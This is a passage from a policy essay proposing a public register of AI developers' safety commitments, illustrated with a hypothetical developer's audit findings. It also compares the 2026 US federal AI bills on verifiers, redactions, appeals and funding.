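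| Duty | After the release, April 5 | After the incident, May 20 | After the appeal, July 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons test | 2.0: met; 2.1: not yet checked | No change | No change |
| 15 working days for outside testers | 2.0: not met, under appeal; 2.1: not yet checked | No change | 2.0: met, corrected on appeal; 2.1: not yet checked |
| Only approved staff open the weights | Both: met, until August 12 | Both: lapsed | No change |
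| Alerts reviewed within 24 hours | Both: not yet checked | Both: under review | No change |
| Loss-of-control assessment | Both: too vague to check | No change | No change |

The biological-weapons finding applies only to Tern 2.0, because a new model might behave differently. The finding about the weights also applies to the new model, because Larkfield keeps both models' weights in the same system.

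The incident does not prove that Larkfield broke either of the promises it affects. The access logs identify people by their passwords, so once passwords are stolen, the logs no longer show that only approved staff opened the weights. That is enough to withdraw the finding of compliance, but not to replace it with a finding of violation. Larkfield also promised to review each alert within 24 hours, and it could have kept that promise and still missed the attack if the attack never set off an alert.

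In March, Tern 2.0 had findings of "met" for two of the five duties. By July 8, Larkfield could truthfully announce that an appeal had cleared it, but Tern 2.1, the model its customers would now be using, would have no current finding of "met" for any of the five.

### Who runs it, and who pays?

A public office should probably keep the register, with auditors, regulators and courts supplying the findings. An office that made all the findings itself would have a reason to defend its mistakes. The office keeping the register would also need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

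A register could easily require more checking than its staff can do. Suppose ten developers each have three models in use, and each model has forty duties that need a separate check. If each of those 1,200 entries takes an auditor three working days, the total is 3,600 days, or about 16 people working full time for a year. By comparison, METR's team inside Anthropic has six people. Every new release would add more work.

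Under OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up. If CAISI missed its deadline, a developer could still say that its model "went through the federal evaluation process". Readers would know that CAISI never finished only if the register marked the model "not yet checked".

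Developers could pay for the register itself without much danger to its independence, because a developer that disliked its entry could not switch to another register. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

It is harder to pay auditors without compromising their independence. The July bill would stop developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but developers would still choose and pay the firm, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Anthropic suggested in June that governments could fund independent evaluators or arrange a shared fund for them, according to the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis of California's SB 813. Until such funding exists, each register entry should also disclose who chose and paid the auditor.

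### Findings that would help a thief

Suppose an auditor discovers that Larkfield's contractors can download its model weights. Publishing how they can do it would help thieves, and even an entry of "not met" would show them where to look. The register could withhold the finding until Larkfield fixes the problem, for up to perhaps 60 days. But if it withheld only bad findings, a delay would reveal the result, so it would have to withhold every security finding for the same 60 days, including the good ones.

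Developers will also want to redact the reports behind the entries. The July FRONTIER Act would make them describe and justify each redaction in a verifier's report. Federal officials or participating state attorneys general who thought a redaction was too broad could ask a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review it. The Under Secretary would have to do so within 30 days, reading the full report if necessary. The Act would not let members of the public ask for a review. A register could let anyone ask, but it might then need a way to reject requests from competitors looking for secrets. The auditor could also state in each entry whether the redactions removed anything important to the conclusion, as METR did in its report on OpenAI.

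### Mistakes and old breaches

Auditors will make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting the companies influence the conclusions. Larkfield could have ten working days before publication to point out a wrong date or a misread log. If it still disagreed with the findings, it could appeal to people who had no part in the audit, and they would publish the reasons for their decision.

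When an appeal succeeds, the register should change the entry's status but keep the original finding in its history. Deleting the finding could hide a useful warning, as it did with American brokers' expunged complaints. Keeping an overturned finding on record might seem unfair to Larkfield, but it would help readers judge the case by showing that it depended on whether four days with an unfinished model counted.

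If the auditor had instead read another company's logs by mistake, readers would learn nothing about Larkfield from the false finding. The register should then remove the finding from Larkfield's page and record the mistake on a page about the auditor.

Proven breaches should also stay visible after they are fixed, because otherwise a developer that broke its rules once would look the same as one that broke them every year. But a developer facing a permanent entry has more reason to fight small findings, which would slow the register down. The register's operator could reduce that incentive by grading breaches by seriousness and showing only the unfixed ones on a developer's main page.

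### When the developer rewrites its promise

Larkfield might decide that 15 working days for outside testers is too long and promise "adequate time" instead. The entry for Tern 2.0 should keep the old wording. The next model's entry would read "too vague to check", with a note that the new wording replaced a promise of 15 working days. Without that note, Larkfield could avoid a "not met" by promising less.

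The register should not calculate what share of its duties a developer has met, because that would reward developers for making promises that are easy to keep. Readers can compare developers fairly only on duties that are the same for everyone. The July FRONTIER Act would have created such duties by giving officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for every large developer's framework.

### Would it favour the largest developers?

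Audits and filings have fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. The July bill defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would equal 1.5 percent of average annual AI spending for a developer at the minimum spending level for "large", and 0.15 percent for one at the minimum for "very large".

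The bill would narrow this gap by giving the very large developers extra duties, but they would have to spend $50 million a year to face the same burden. On the other hand, a good record might be worth more to a smaller developer. A hospital that has never heard of Larkfield could read an auditor's findings and might not need to choose a well-known developer instead. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

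The thresholds also leave a gap. A developer must pass both to count as large, so a lab that has spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would not appear on the bill's public list, even if it were using a dangerous model internally.

### From a list of names to a licence

OpenAI called for licensing powerful AI models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers, register information about their models and audit them. To get a licence, a developer would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents, according to the Office of Sen. Blumenthal.

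The main proposals of 2026 initially called for less disclosure. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft under which CAISI would periodically publish aggregate summaries of audit findings. Readers might have learned that three developers had serious problems, but not which ones.

Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would create what *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the first federal registry of frontier developers. Like New York's register, its public list would name large developers that had filed a disclosure statement. A developer that operated without a current statement or filed a false one would owe $10,000 a day.

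The bill's reporting rules would help outsiders more than the list would. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also need a government-licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. A developer that followed a weak framework could pass the audit but fail the verifier's assessment. Developers would have to publish both reports, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving them. They would also have to include summaries in their model reports in a machine-readable format, so a register could import some of its entries automatically.

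But a favourable report could stay on a developer's website for up to seven months after the verifier had withdrawn its conclusion. Once the verifier decided that the conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to notify the government and the developer. The July text does not require anyone to publish that notice, and it exempts verifiers' reports from federal freedom-of-information requests. The verifier's next regular report could be six months away, and the developer could take another month to publish it.

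*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a practical objection in its title. An office with few staff could license verifiers but do little to check their work.

The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes the bill targeted. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

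### The three bills of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals, according to Hashim and colleagues: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a register would need separate entries for state and federal duties.

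Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would examine the models. Of the three bills, MONITOR would come closest to giving AI models the kind of official status that British financial firms have, and anyone could check a claim of approval against the regulator's records. But an approval covers only the model that officials considered, so the register would have to show when a later change had made the approval out of date.

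SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, so a developer could not pass by making only weak promises. Rep. Sara Jacobs said the aim was that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of SAFE's measures would not start for 18 months, and developers might release several generations of models in that time.

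The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent verifiers. A register entry based on a verifier's report would show a private firm's judgment, as an Illinois audit will.

SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists at least three Republican sponsors for the July version of FRONTIER, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters of any bill that doesn't pass within weeks will have to start again in the next Congress.

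The bills also differ on who should do the testing. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed verifiers, because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, likes that verifiers would compete and that the government could revoke their licences. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress should not simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet".

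That is a reason to fund research into tests, but it applies to private verifiers as much as to CAISI. Competition might produce better tests, or it might let developers choose the most lenient verifier. The July bill tried to prevent this by revoking the licence of any verifier whose approved models later proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill also made verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence was the main penalty they faced. A register could help identify lenient verifiers by showing how often each one's findings lapsed or were overturned on appeal.

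### Objections to a register

Some critics doubt that anyone could fill in the entries. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and enough resources for complex audits. This objection is strong for entries that require measuring the risk of losing control of a model, but much weaker for many others. Any competent auditor could find out how many days Larkfield's testers had, or how quickly its staff reviewed alerts.

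A register could start with the duties that are easy to check, but auditors might then spend all their time on those and neglect the most dangerous risks. It would have to list the harder ones from the beginning, marked "not yet checked", so that readers could see what the auditors had left out.

Readers may also take an entry for a seal of approval, as investors did with London Capital & Finance's place on the British financial register. Leaving out an overall compliance status would help, because Larkfield would then have no single line to cite as proof that it complies. The law could also forbid developers from advertising their presence on the register as an endorsement. Some customers would still mistake an entry for approval, especially if they saw only a company's own summary of its entries.

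Publishing a "not met" finding could also push developers toward promises too vague to break. The label "too vague to check" is meant to make such promises embarrassing, but it would work only if customers or investors cared. Officials would address the problem more reliably by setting minimum requirements.

The register would also depend on records that companies control. An auditor given incomplete logs could honestly enter "met" when the duty had been broken, and employees would be most likely to know. The July FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. A register should let employees report incorrect entries confidentially. To stop competitors from damaging a company with invented tips, the register's staff could look for some supporting evidence before changing an entry's status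 to "under review".
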